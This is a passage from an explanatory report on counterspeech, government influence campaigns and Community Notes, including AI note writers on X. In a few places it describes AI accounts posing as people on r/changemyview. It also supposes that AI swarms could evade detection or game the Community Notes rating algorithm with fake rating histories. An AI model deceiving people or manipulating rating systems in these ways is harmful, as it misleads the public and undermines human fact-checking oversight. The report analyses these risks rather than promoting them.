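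The researchers' program turned each tweet into 300 numbers that reflected its wording, then estimated the probability that it came from one group or the other. The final score averaged the estimates of 25 versions of the program. When the program had to assign every tweet in a test set to a group, it scored 0.76 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. For their main analysis, the researchers counted a tweet as neutral unless the program was at least 70% confident. Under this rule, it assigned 57% of the test tweets to a group, with an F1 of 0.88. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the judgements of people who had read 5,000 of the tweets.

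The program only measures how much a tweet sounds like one of the two groups. The words most typical of the "hate" side included Merkel and various terms for migrants, while those most typical of the "counterspeech" side included Nazis and Chemnitz, a city where the far right held large rallies in late summer 2018. A change of subject from migrants to neo-Nazis could therefore look like a change from hate to counterspeech. Nor was counterspeech always conciliatory. One tweet that the researchers give as a typical example says that AfD voters vote for Nazis.

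### The change in 2018

*Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland, Young and colleagues, 2020) applied the program to conversations from January 2015 to December 2018 that started under tweets by 23 prominent accounts of news organisations, journalists and politicians. It reported 181,370 conversations, but a later paper corrected this to 130,394, with about 1.17 million tweets.

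Until May 2018, about 30% of the tweets counted as hate and 13% as counterspeech. After Reconquista Internet formed, hate declined and counterspeech rose until about September, when hate levelled off at around 25%, about a sixth lower than before, and counterspeech at around 21–22%.

Much of this fall could have happened without anyone writing fewer hateful tweets. Suppose that out of 100 tweets, 30 are hateful, 13 are counterspeech and 57 are neutral. If volunteers add 11 more counterspeech tweets, counterspeech rises to just under 22% of the total and hate falls to 27%. Dilution alone would then explain three of the five percentage points. Onlookers may still benefit, because they see a more balanced discussion, but the person under attack receives as much abuse as before.

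In 2017 and early 2018, a rise in counterspeech tended to be followed the next day by more hate and less counterspeech. After May 2018, it tended to be followed by less hate and more counterspeech. Garland and colleagues had expected the later pattern from research on bullying, where bystanders are more willing to defend a victim if others do too. However, dilution could also produce it, since a burst of counterspeech that lasts two days lowers the share of hate on the second day.

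Within conversations, the results were less encouraging. The researchers compared the tone before and after each tweet in 82,132 conversations. Soon after the movement formed, counterspeech again tended to draw conversations away from hate. For several months after that, almost every kind of tweet preceded more hate, before counterspeech recovered in the autumn. That summer backlash is hard to explain if the volunteers were calming the people they answered. Garland and colleagues suggest it reflected the far-right rallies across Germany.

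### Which replies came before less hate

Jana Lasser, Garland and others returned to these conversations in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, published in 2025. This time, trained annotators labelled 15,692 tweets for hate speech and type of argument, and the researchers used these labels to train new programs. That makes their measure of hate more trustworthy than one based on group membership. The researchers also found that hate declined after Reconquista Internet formed, but they call the decline a "brief dip". Hate then began to rise again, though by the end of 2018 it had not returned to its earlier level.

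The researchers looked for effects at three scales. For single replies, they picked out cases where one person tweeted, another replied and the first then tweeted again. They compared replies of one kind with other replies to similar tweets, taking account of the discussion's size and the popularity of the person replied to. At the two larger scales, they followed 3,569 discussions of at least 50 tweets, and daily averages over all 1,461 days.

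| Kind of tweet | What followed |
|---|---|
| Plain opinion without insults | Less hate and toxicity at all three scales |
| Sarcasm, irony or cynicism | Less hate and toxicity within discussions |
| Facts, honest questions, or pointing out contradictions | Less toxicity, but more "extreme" speech |
| Insults | Not analysed separately |

The researchers left out insults because these overlapped too heavily with hostile statements about other groups. Such statements tended to precede more hate, and even friendly mentions of groups often did too. The benefits of plain opinions were small and appeared mostly in the next tweet or on the same day.

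The result for plain opinions may reflect the absence of abuse more than the value of opinions, because the analysis of single replies compared opinions with all other replies, including insults. The researchers also could not observe everything that makes someone answer calmly, such as a sense that the other person is open to discussion.

The result for facts also does not contradict the success of evidence in *Just the Facts*, which measured people's beliefs after private conversations. The German Twitter study counted tweets as "extreme" if they resembled those of either organised group. Factual replies may therefore have increased measured extremity by attracting more opponents of the far right, even if nobody became more hateful.

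### Whether the volunteers caused the change

Garland and colleagues make no causal claim, because they had no comparable set of conversations that the volunteers left alone. They chose the 23 accounts partly on advice from Reconquista Internet members about where the two groups were active. One was Böhmermann's account, where his supporters were especially likely to gather. The results therefore describe the places that volunteers defended, and the trolls may have moved elsewhere.

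Several other things could have reduced hate at about the same time:

- Press reports in February and the documentary in April exposed Reconquista Germanica's methods, which may have made members more cautious.
- Böhmermann's call to block and report accounts may have led Twitter to suspend some of them. When the researchers later tried to collect the same material again, they found that much of it had gone and that Twitter had banned or suspended many of the users.
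- A German law on online hate speech, the Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, had applied in full since January 2018. It required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint.
- In May 2018 Twitter announced that it would make replies from disruptive accounts less visible.

The law is the least convincing explanation, because it took full effect four months before the trend changed. The other explanations fit the timing about as well as the volunteers' work does.

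Later events also weaken the case for crediting the volunteers. Reconquista Internet had lost most of its active members and split into smaller groups by the end of July, yet counterspeech kept rising until about September. The smaller groups may have continued the work, but the rallies in Chemnitz and the large protests against them gave many other people a reason to write about the far right.

The data may understate the decline. The researchers collected the conversations between June and December 2018, so Twitter and its users had had years to delete hateful tweets from 2015 but only weeks or months for those from late 2018. The earlier years probably had more hate than the researchers measured.

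The volunteers very likely increased counterspeech, since thousands of people set out to write it and its share then rose sharply. The evidence that they made hateful users write less is much weaker. Randomised trials of single replies have found small effects at best, so a sixth is better treated as a generous upper estimate of the volunteers' effect than as the likely figure.

### What AI agents could take over

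Automation would solve the volunteers' most obvious problem, keeping people involved. Fewer than one in ten of those who registered stayed active. In *Combatting online hate*, Hansen, Lindekilde and colleagues (2024) explain that such work is hard to sustain because everyone benefits from a more civil discussion, but each person who steps in bears the burden and gains little personally. AI agents would not drop out for these reasons.

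But the number of replies matters partly as evidence of public opinion. Garland and colleagues argue that many opposing voices in a discussion show readers how common that view is in the wider population, which encourages those who agree to speak up. A thousand replies from openly labelled bots would be evidence only that someone had paid for them. Bots that posed as citizens might have the intended effect, but only until people found out, as they did on r/changemyview. The finding about plain opinions raises a similar difficulty, because a bot's opinion isn't the opinion of a fellow citizen.

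One of the makers of *Lösch Dich* told the Goethe-Institut, in *Spreading hate on the Internet*, that three of them had posted enough friendly comments under a YouTube video to look like hundreds of people. They knew that trolls were planning to attack it and wanted to support the person in it. The trolls responded by directing even more abuse at that person. This is a single anecdote, and a real crowd might have provoked the same reaction. Real crowds can also do harm. Lasser and colleagues note that critics accused the international volunteer network #iamhere of bullying after so many members answered one post that they overwhelmed the discussion. Bots could accidentally overwhelm discussions many times a day.

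AI agents could be more useful for calling people to help, as Benesch and Buerger would prefer. Reconquista Internet relied on members to notice an attack and share the link, whereas an AI system could monitor thousands of discussions and alert volunteers within minutes. Some groups of such volunteers already exist. The Swedish Facebook group #jagärhär had more than 67,000 members when DW reported on it, and its German counterpart had attracted almost 30,000. But the number of members willing to reply on a given day would limit this approach.

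An attacker with an AI swarm would not have that limit, and would also be harder to expose. Reconquista Germanica needed thousands of people, so it had to advertise, interview strangers and post its orders where every member could read them. This allowed journalists and researchers to get inside the group. A swarm's operator needs no recruits, so defenders would probably have to detect the swarm from how its accounts behave.

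## Government counter-campaigns that failed or backfired

Reconquista Internet depended on volunteers, most of whom soon stopped taking part. A government can hire staff and buy advertising, so it ought to reach more people and keep going for longer. The United States government has tried this several times, and four of its campaigns, two open and two secret, went badly. None used AI to argue with people, but a government that deployed benevolent agents could run into the same problems.

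### Adverts against marijuana

Between 1998 and 2004 Congress gave over $1.2 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy ran the campaign to stop people aged 9 to 18 from starting to use drugs, especially marijuana, and to persuade occasional users to quit. Its adverts taught ways of refusing drugs, promoted other activities or described the harm drugs do.

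The company Westat and the University of Pennsylvania evaluated the campaign under contracts worth $42.7 million. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn et al., 2008) reports the main results. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people up to four times between September 1999 and June 2004, starting with 8,117 participants and ending with 5,126. They played recent adverts and asked how often participants had seen or heard them. The researchers could then check whether non-users who remembered more adverts in one round thought or behaved differently by the next.

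The campaign reached its audience. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009) reported that 94% of young people remembered at least one anti-drug message a month, with a median of two to three a week. But marijuana use was as common in 2004 as in 2000. Among non-users who saw fewer than 4 adverts a month, 82.3% said in the next survey round that they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who saw 12 or more. Between the last two rounds, young people who had seen more adverts were also slightly more likely to start using marijuana.

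The evidence that the campaign failed is strong, because the study was large enough to detect the benefits the drug-policy office had expected. The office disputed the findings, but GAO's social scientists judged them sound. The evidence of harm is weaker. Higher rates of starting marijuana appeared in only one round and, over the whole campaign, in certain subgroups, including girls and children aged 12½ to 13 (GAO, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*). Because the evaluators compared several subgroups, some of these results could be due to chance. They also couldn't randomly assign people to see the adverts. They adjusted for many differences between young people, but those already curious about marijuana may still have noticed and remembered more adverts.

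Hornik and Jacobsohn think that the adverts, if they did cause harm, may have done so by implying that drug use was common. A teenager who sees several warnings a week might conclude that many of their peers use marijuana, and become more willing to try it. The survey offers some support for this, since non-users who had seen more adverts were more likely to think that their peers used marijuana. Automated counterspeech could have a similar side effect. Someone who keeps seeing a bot's replies to hateful posts might conclude that such posts are more common and more acceptable than they are.

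The lack of any benefit is easier to explain, because young people had already heard a great deal about drugs from schools, parents and the media, and the campaign added only about a minute of messages a week. Congress gave the campaign $60 million for 2008, less than half of what the president had requested. According to GAO, Senate staff cited GAO's report on the campaign as one reason for the lower amount.

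### Arguing with Islamic State in public

In December 2013 the State Department's Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications started "Think Again Turn Away", a campaign on Twitter and Facebook. The campaign aimed to "expose the facts about terrorists and their propaganda", according to BuzzFeed News' *State Department's Terrorist Trolling Team Releases Graphic Anti-ISIS Video* (2014). National Review described staff posting memes and videos, sharing evidence of extremists' brutality and tweeting comebacks at well-known jihadists.

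The State Department's public arguments with jihadists drew the sharpest criticism. Rita Katz, who directed a company that monitors jihadists online, said they gave jihadists "legitimacy and a stage on which to project their messages". A propagandist who provokes a reply from the US government can show it to followers as proof of importance. The exchange may also introduce the propagandist to people who follow the State Department.

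Alberto Fernandez, who oversaw the campaign, argued that the government had to "contest the space" it had previously left to the enemy, according to the American Security Project. Without a reply, an undecided reader would see only Islamic State's side. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Katz nor Fernandez offered figures on who read the exchanges or whether they influenced anyone. The claim that the campaign backfired is therefore an expert's opinion. Bär and colleagues at least measured what happened to the hateful users they answered.

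The staff also made mistakes in public. Vice's *Think Again Turn Away* page lists a story about the account tweeting and then deleting a photograph of Islamic State fighters killed in air strikes. But better staff could not have solved the problem that the messages came from the State Department. MERIP's *Think Again Turn Away from Lousy Public Diplomacy* (2015) listed the torture at Abu Ghraib, the invasion of Iraq and civilian deaths from drone strikes among the scandals that outweighed anything the department could tweet. According to The Verge Today (2015), a panel of six marketing experts, some from Google and Twitter, questioned in 2015 whether the government should be doing this work at all, especially under the State Department's seal, and the department considered scaling it down.

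An AI agent working openly for the same department would have the same problem. An audience that distrusts the United States may dismiss a message when it learns who sent it, even if the message is accurate. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive, but the label did not mention a government.

### Fake accounts with few followers

Governments can avoid this by hiding who they are. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted American interests and attacked American rivals. They gave some of the data to the social media analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which examined it in *Unheard Voice* (2022). CyberScoop reported that the network included more than 150 Twitter accounts and dozens of Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and groups, active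 at various times since March 2012. Meta confirmed to The Record that the network it removed came from the United States.

The operators created fake personas with AI-generated profile photographs, set up news outlets as fronts and coordinated their tweets. Their audiences were mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of their material was false or unverified, including a rumour that Iran had returned the bodies of Afghan refugees with organs missing.

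A few videos spread widely on Facebook, but according to the report's figures, quoted in Risky Business' *The Case Against Western Propaganda*, the "vast majority" of posts received no more than a handful of likes or retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Likes are a crude measure, but a campaign that gets so little response after years of work probably hasn't changed many minds.

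Deceit therefore doesn't guarantee an audience. Unlike the Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview, these accounts had to attract their own readers. An AI swarm that joined existing discussions might do better, but people would still have to pay attention to it.

Exposing the campaign probably had more influence than the campaign itself, as Risky Business observed. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 report, explains in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) that the Pentagon reviewed its secret online operations soon afterwards. Officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when they posted the truth.

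### A secret campaign against a vaccine

In early 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan or that the virus came from a US Army laboratory. Chinese intelligence officers also set up fake accounts to spread the laboratory story. A Reuters investigation, published in TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), revealed how the US military responded.

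The military could have truthfully answered that there was no evidence for either story, and that would have been enough. Instead, it set out to discredit the masks, test kits and vaccines that China was offering to poorer countries. Reuters found at least 300 Twitter/X accounts that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. The accounts posed as Filipinos, and a typical tweet urged people not to trust China because both the virus and the vaccine came from there. Another post called the vaccine fake months before one was available.

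People running online accounts from a military base in Florida told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin and might be forbidden to them. The manufacturer, Sinovac, said it contained no pork, and many religious authorities held that even a vaccine containing pork would be permissible because it saves lives. The World Health Organization approved Sinovac's vaccine, although American vaccines proved more effective.

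Nobody knows how many people the campaign put off vaccination. Reuters could not determine how widely the posts spread or whether they caused any deaths. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. There were other possible causes, since many Filipinos distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine, and many already distrusted China. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, equal to less than 0.1% of the country's population, though posts can travel beyond an account's followers.

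The Pentagon had, in effect, responded to a false story about the origin of COVID-19 by discouraging people from protecting themselves against it. Even if the campaign deterred only a few people, the harm could have been serious. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year, so people who refused it often had no good alternative. Health experts told Reuters that doubts about one vaccine can also spread to others.

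At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass diplomats when they ran such operations against China and Russia. In the summer of 2020, Facebook told the military that Facebook staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up because many were used for counterterrorism, and promised to stop the Covid propaganda. But the campaign continued into 2021, and some posting went on even after the White House ordered the military to stop that spring.

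A senior officer told Reuters that those involved "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective" and wanted to "drag China through the mud". Giving a state tools for "defensive" persuasion is dangerous because the people who run them decide what counts as an attack or a response, and can hide illegitimate uses behind legitimate ones. The operation would have failed the tests that Schroeder and colleagues proposed in *Science*, which include open labelling and independent oversight.

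AI agents could make such abuse harder to discover. Reuters pieced the story together from interviews with more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers. An operation run by AI agents with only a few human supervisors would have fewer potential witnesses and fewer people who might refuse to take part.

The Pentagon told the Philippine government in a June 2024 document that it had "made some missteps in our Covid-related messaging" and had greatly improved oversight since 2022, The Express Tribune reported. Neither government published the document. Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, described it on a podcast, and Reuters then reviewed it, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024).

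### RAND's study of counter-extremist bots

While the military was using fake accounts, the State Department and a Pentagon counterterrorism office were paying for advice on whether to automate this kind of work. *Counter-Radicalization Bot Research* (Marcellino, Magnuson and colleagues, 2020), a report for the research institute RAND, reviewed what bots could do about groups such as Islamic State. The researchers interviewed 22 experts and assessed 12 kinds of bot for technical feasibility, risk and likely impact. They finished in August 2018, so their judgements describe the technology of that time.

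| Bot | What it would do | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker | Connect people at risk of radicalisation with support groups | Among the most promising |
| Prompter | Suggest replies for a person to edit and send | Lowest risk of all |
| Influence | Talk to people at risk one to one | More persuasive if it poses as a person, but riskier |
| Dis/inform | Broadcast helpful messages | Considerable risk, limited impact |
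| Astroturf | Make existing anti-extremist posts look more popular | Risky, but perhaps less so than broadcasting |
| Noise | Flood extremist hashtags with other material | High risk, little reward |
| Policeman | Find extremist accounts and report them | Feasible, but adds little |
| Exposer | Publicly identify hostile bots and trolls | Most practical way to disrupt a network |
| Zombie | Take over an opponent's bots | Extreme risk, mostly beyond the technology |
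| Masquerade | Pose as a recruit to waste recruiters' time | Unpromising |
| Harvest | Befriend extremists to collect private information | Feasible, but extreme risk |
| Mousetrap | Pose as a supporter to enter closed groups | Harder than harvesting, with added legal risk |

RAND preferred options that either keep a person in charge of the conversation or tell the public something true. Benesch and Buerger reached a similar view about counterspeech. Language models have since removed much of the technical difficulty. RAND wrote that bots could not hold a long conversation without arousing suspicion, but the AI accounts on r/changemyview passed as people for months. The legal and ethical objections remain, and government restraint now depends more on them.

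American law limits such programmes. The First Amendment protects much extremist speech, so using a government bot to report posts to a platform could amount to censorship if the company feels pressure to comply. The government may not favour one religion over another, which makes it risky to choose targets by their faith or to promote moderate versions of it. The Smith-Mundt Act restricts propaganda aimed at Americans, and a bot's operators often can't tell where its readers live.

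Even a successful conversation could cause legal trouble. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that helping two designated terrorist groups resolve conflicts peacefully counted as illegal support for them. Marcellino and colleagues ask whether courts might take the same view of a bot that tries to persuade Islamic State members to defect. They suggest approaching people who have not yet joined instead. A bot that poses as an extremist might also entrap someone or promote the group's cause. One lawyer told them that "government cannot outsource what it cannot do", so hiring a charity or company to run the bot would not remove these limits.

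RAND nevertheless concluded that bots were a workable approach and recommended investing where the likely benefits were high and the risks low. It advised the government to:

- make transparency the default and ask platforms for permission
- put each operation through a legal review and consider what precedent it would set for other countries
- keep counter-extremist programmes separate from law enforcement and intelligence where appropriate
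- start with prompter bots or with projects run by charities and partner countries
- put more effort into detecting other people's bots than into disguising its own

Several experts warned that the public would eventually learn of any government bot programme, saying "It's a matter of when, not if." The anti-vaccine campaign began less than two years after RAND finished its research, and the public did learn of it.

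RAND told agencies to be honest, but also noted that bots get a better response when they appear to belong to the audience's own group and have many followers. Munger's fake Twitter accounts worked best under similar conditions. RAND accepted that many potentially valuable programmes would stop working if people knew the US government was behind them, so an agency that followed its advice on honesty would have to give those programmes up.

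### The case for the defenders

Counter-campaigns may look less effective than they are, because their failures are easier to document than their successes. A secret operation attracts attention when someone exposes it, and a person persuaded not to join a terrorist group leaves no record of that decision. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) discusses this difficulty for the Redirect Method, which shows moderate videos to people who search for extremist material.

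Counter-campaigns are hard to evaluate because recruitment is rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who see extremist material would join a group, and that a campaign halves this risk. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, there would be, on average, one recruit without the campaign and half a recruit with it. Researchers could not tell that difference from chance. So "Think Again Turn Away" may have done some good that no one measured.

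The argument is weaker for secret campaigns, because secrecy hides failures as well as successes. The Pentagon's review of its operations found other messaging that a senior official told Reuters was "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The official would not say what the messaging was.

Weak measurement doesn't explain the failure of the anti-drug adverts either, because they had an expensive evaluation and a common behaviour to measure. A later study, summarised in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, followed 2,993 adolescents for a year and found that existing users who liked the adverts went on to use less marijuana. But the users who liked the adverts may have been those who already wanted to stop.

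The campaign may have improved after the government redesigned it as "Above the Influence", which linked avoiding drugs to independence and personal goals. Michael Slater and colleagues, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that young people who had seen more of the new adverts were less likely to start using marijuana, and they saw no sign of the earlier harm. Their study relied on self-reports and associations, as did the evaluation of the earlier adverts, so anyone who accepts this success has little reason to dismiss the earlier failure.

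The most impressive result comes from "truth", an anti-smoking campaign in Florida. By the end of its first year, 96% of young people knew of it, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. Between 1998 and 2001, the smoking rate among young people in the study fell by 31.3%. When the campaign ended, the decline slowed, and among those aged 15 or younger it stopped. This suggests the adverts helped. But teenage smoking was falling across the country, and these figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the drop "truth" caused.

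Florida's campaign probably did good, but the federal anti-drug campaign did none despite having almost the same reach. Repeating a benevolent message many times is therefore not enough. A defender who doesn't test messages first may spend a large budget on one that has no effect or makes things worse.

### What the government still does in 2026

The State Department has lost most of its capacity for this work. The Global Engagement Center, which took over from the office behind "Think Again Turn Away", closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority expire. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that had replaced it.

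After its review, the Pentagon withdrew parts of the 2019 order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats and restricted psychological operations aimed at whole populations. But in February 2024 General Dynamics IT, the main contractor on the anti-vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

In May 2026 DiResta described a network of seven news sites linked to earlier Pentagon projects. They publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. Google's records show that General Dynamics IT advertises all seven, though this does not prove who commissions or edits them. The sites carry only a general notice of US government funding and don't mention the military.

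The sites buy advertising to attract readers and don't seem to use fake accounts. Posts from their main accounts on X had more than 67 million views, most of them for Entorno Diario, a site aimed at Latin America that has since closed. Its Spanish account averaged almost 250,000 views per post, while its English account, which posted similar material, averaged 18. DiResta concludes that paid promotion caused the difference. Advertising can evidently provide the reach that the fake accounts lacked, but views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

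The articles are also more accurate than the old propaganda. DiResta checked 42 from Entorno Diario with the help of two language models and found only one major factual error. But none of the site's many articles about China appeared to show the country's involvement in the region in a good light, and some paltered, meaning they arranged true facts to suggest a false conclusion. One linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away. Paltering also made Costello and colleagues' truthful chatbot misleading.

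About two dozen suspicious readers asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims. Grok assessed the claims one at a time, and none of the replies DiResta reviewed mentioned that the US government had paid for the site. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one user who had worked that out.

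## Whether corrections reach the people who saw the falsehood

Advertising can reach millions of people, but it can't easily target those who have already seen a particular false story. Professional fact-checkers have long had the same problem. In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018), Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked the web browsing of 2,525 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. About one in four visited a fake news site, but fact-checks of the false stories almost never reached the people who had read them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) compared false claims about elections with the fact-checks that addressed them and found that the problem persisted.

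Community Notes, the correction system on X, displays each correction as a note directly under the post. Everyone who sees the post later can see the note, but people who saw it earlier may never come back to it. Reach therefore depends on how many misleading posts get a note, and how soon.

### How a note gets shown

Contributors are X users who have signed up and met certain conditions. A note goes through four steps:

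1. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and marks the post as misleading or not misleading.
2. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public can't see it yet.
3. An algorithm uses the ratings to estimate how helpful people with different views find the note.
4. If the estimate passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings, X shows the note to everyone.

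The algorithm does not count votes. It treats each rating as a sum of several parts:

**predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)**

The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from millions of past ratings. It isn't given raters' politics, but the viewpoints it infers closely match their political leanings. Suppose left-leaning raters all call a note helpful and right-leaning raters all call it unhelpful. The last term accounts for that pattern, so the note's estimated helpfulness stays low even if most of the raters are on the left. If both groups call the note helpful, slant can't explain their agreement, and the estimate rises. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the algorithm also pulls every estimate towards zero, so a good note with few ratings scores lower than an equally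 good one with many.

These rules make it hard for one political side to label the other's posts, but they also keep most notes hidden. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90% are never published. Some divide raters along political lines, while many others don't get enough ratings.

Organised groups can also get a note removed. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a conspiracy channel on Telegram asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful after X began showing it. The note disappeared about a day later. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. An AI swarm might do this more effectively if its accounts first built up rating histories that made them look like people who disagree with each other.

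### What notes achieve, and when they arrive

To measure the effect of a note, researchers have to estimate how a post would have spread without it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X showed a note on 6,757 of them, or 16.9%. The researchers compared each of these with an average of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match how the post had spread before its note appeared.

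In the 48 hours after it appeared, the note cut new reposts by 46.1%, new likes by 44.1% and new views by 13.5%. But much of the activity had taken place before then, so over the whole life of the post the note reduced reposts by only 11.6% and views by only 5.5%.

| Time between post and note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
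| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts in the slowest group gained 13.6% more new views after the note than the researchers would have expected without it. A late correction can apparently draw attention to a post people had stopped looking at.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that Community Notes on X cut later reposts by 62.0% between October 2022 and June 2024. The effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first two months to about 70% by the end of the period. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. But the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and posts that received notes got, on average, half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

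So notes can work well on individual posts and still do little to reduce misinformation overall. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found that engagement with misleading posts fell after X expanded the programme, but so did engagement with other posts that contributors had checked. It suggested that the delay before notes appear might explain why they had made no visible difference.

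### How many viewers a note can reach

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut a post's views by 13.5% after they appeared, but by only 5.5% over the life of the post. This suggests that, without a note, roughly 41% of all views (5.5 ÷ 13.5) would have come after the time the note appeared.

The average post in their study would have had 2.89 million views without a note. About 1.71 million of these, or 59%, came before the note appeared. The note prevented about 160,000, or 5.5%. The remaining 1.02 million views, about 35%, had the note underneath. The note would have offset at most 41% of the harm done by that post, even if it completely corrected everyone who saw it. If it undid half the harm to each person who saw it, it would have offset about 23%.

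Most misleading posts never get a note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that at least one user had asked Grok to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 7.0% ended up with a visible note. If notes were about as delayed as in 2023, they appeared in about 3% of all views of the posts Grok judged false (0.07 × 0.41).

The 3% estimate is probably a little low, because popular posts are more likely to get notes. Posts with a visible note made up 3.3% of all the questioned posts but received 5.3% of the likes. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to nearly 5%. Notes may also appear sooner now than they did in 2023. But somebody had doubted each of these posts enough to ask about it, and false posts that nobody questions may be even less likely to get a note.

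The calculation counts views, although one person may view a post several times. It also leaves out people who saw the post early and heard about the note later, perhaps through a notification. Neither is likely to change the main result. Even if every note had appeared immediately, more than nine in ten of the false posts would still have had no note. Adding notes would therefore help more than speeding them up, and AI can write almost any number of them.

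### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and anyone can build one with any model. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at X, describe how they control quality.

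A new AI writer on X first submits at least 50 practice notes. Automated checks test whether the links work and whether the notes avoid abuse, address the post's claim and leave out opinion. An AI writer that passes can write notes for people to rate. X then sets its daily limit by subtracting the share of its recent notes that raters rejected from the share that became public. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500, which gives operators a strong reason not to flood the system.

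The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, chooses the best from each and puts them through filters. One filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. The system also monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became public, while using only 22% of the ratings.

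AI's share of the notes grew very quickly. From September 2025 to March 2026, AI wrote only 7.4% of proposed notes and 13.9% of public ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of public notes rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined. AI seems to have added to human work more than it replaced it. Of the posts with a public note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by AI.

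Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters could see which notes were written by AI, yet they rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among politically moderate raters and smaller among those with stronger views, especially on the right. It was greatest on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories and almost absent for posts about AI-generated content.

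Only 13.1% of Li and Bakker's AI notes became public, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones.

R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes became public, compared with 8.9% of human ones. This comparison is unfair to people because about 18% of human notes said that a post was *not* misleading. X never shows such notes to the public, as Wack and Warren explain, and AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.8%, which is still well below the AI rate.

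These studies measured what raters thought of the notes but did not have experts check whether the notes were true. Agreement between opposing sides is good evidence against partisan bias, but both sides can accept the same mistake. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note, and some notes corrected jokes.

AI writers have become faster at proposing notes. In June 2026, when X's system and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, X's came first 60% of the time. But people still have to rate the notes, and R Street found that AI-written notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

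Writing notes instantly would not remove the delay either. Even in the largest feed that X offers to AI writers, the median post is already about three hours old. Ratings take another six hours, and by about nine hours a typical post has had more than half of its reposts. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of posts, but it shows that volunteers' rating time now limits the system more than writing does. R Street calculated that AI writers need about 304 ratings for each note that becomes public, compared with 908 for human writers, so AI writers use volunteers' time more efficiently.

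Relying on a few AI writers is a weakness. Eight of them wrote 50.3% of all public notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. A flaw in one model could now affect thousands of corrections. X also has its own interests on the platform, and although it can't choose which notes become public, its software now writes about half of them.

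### Asking Grok

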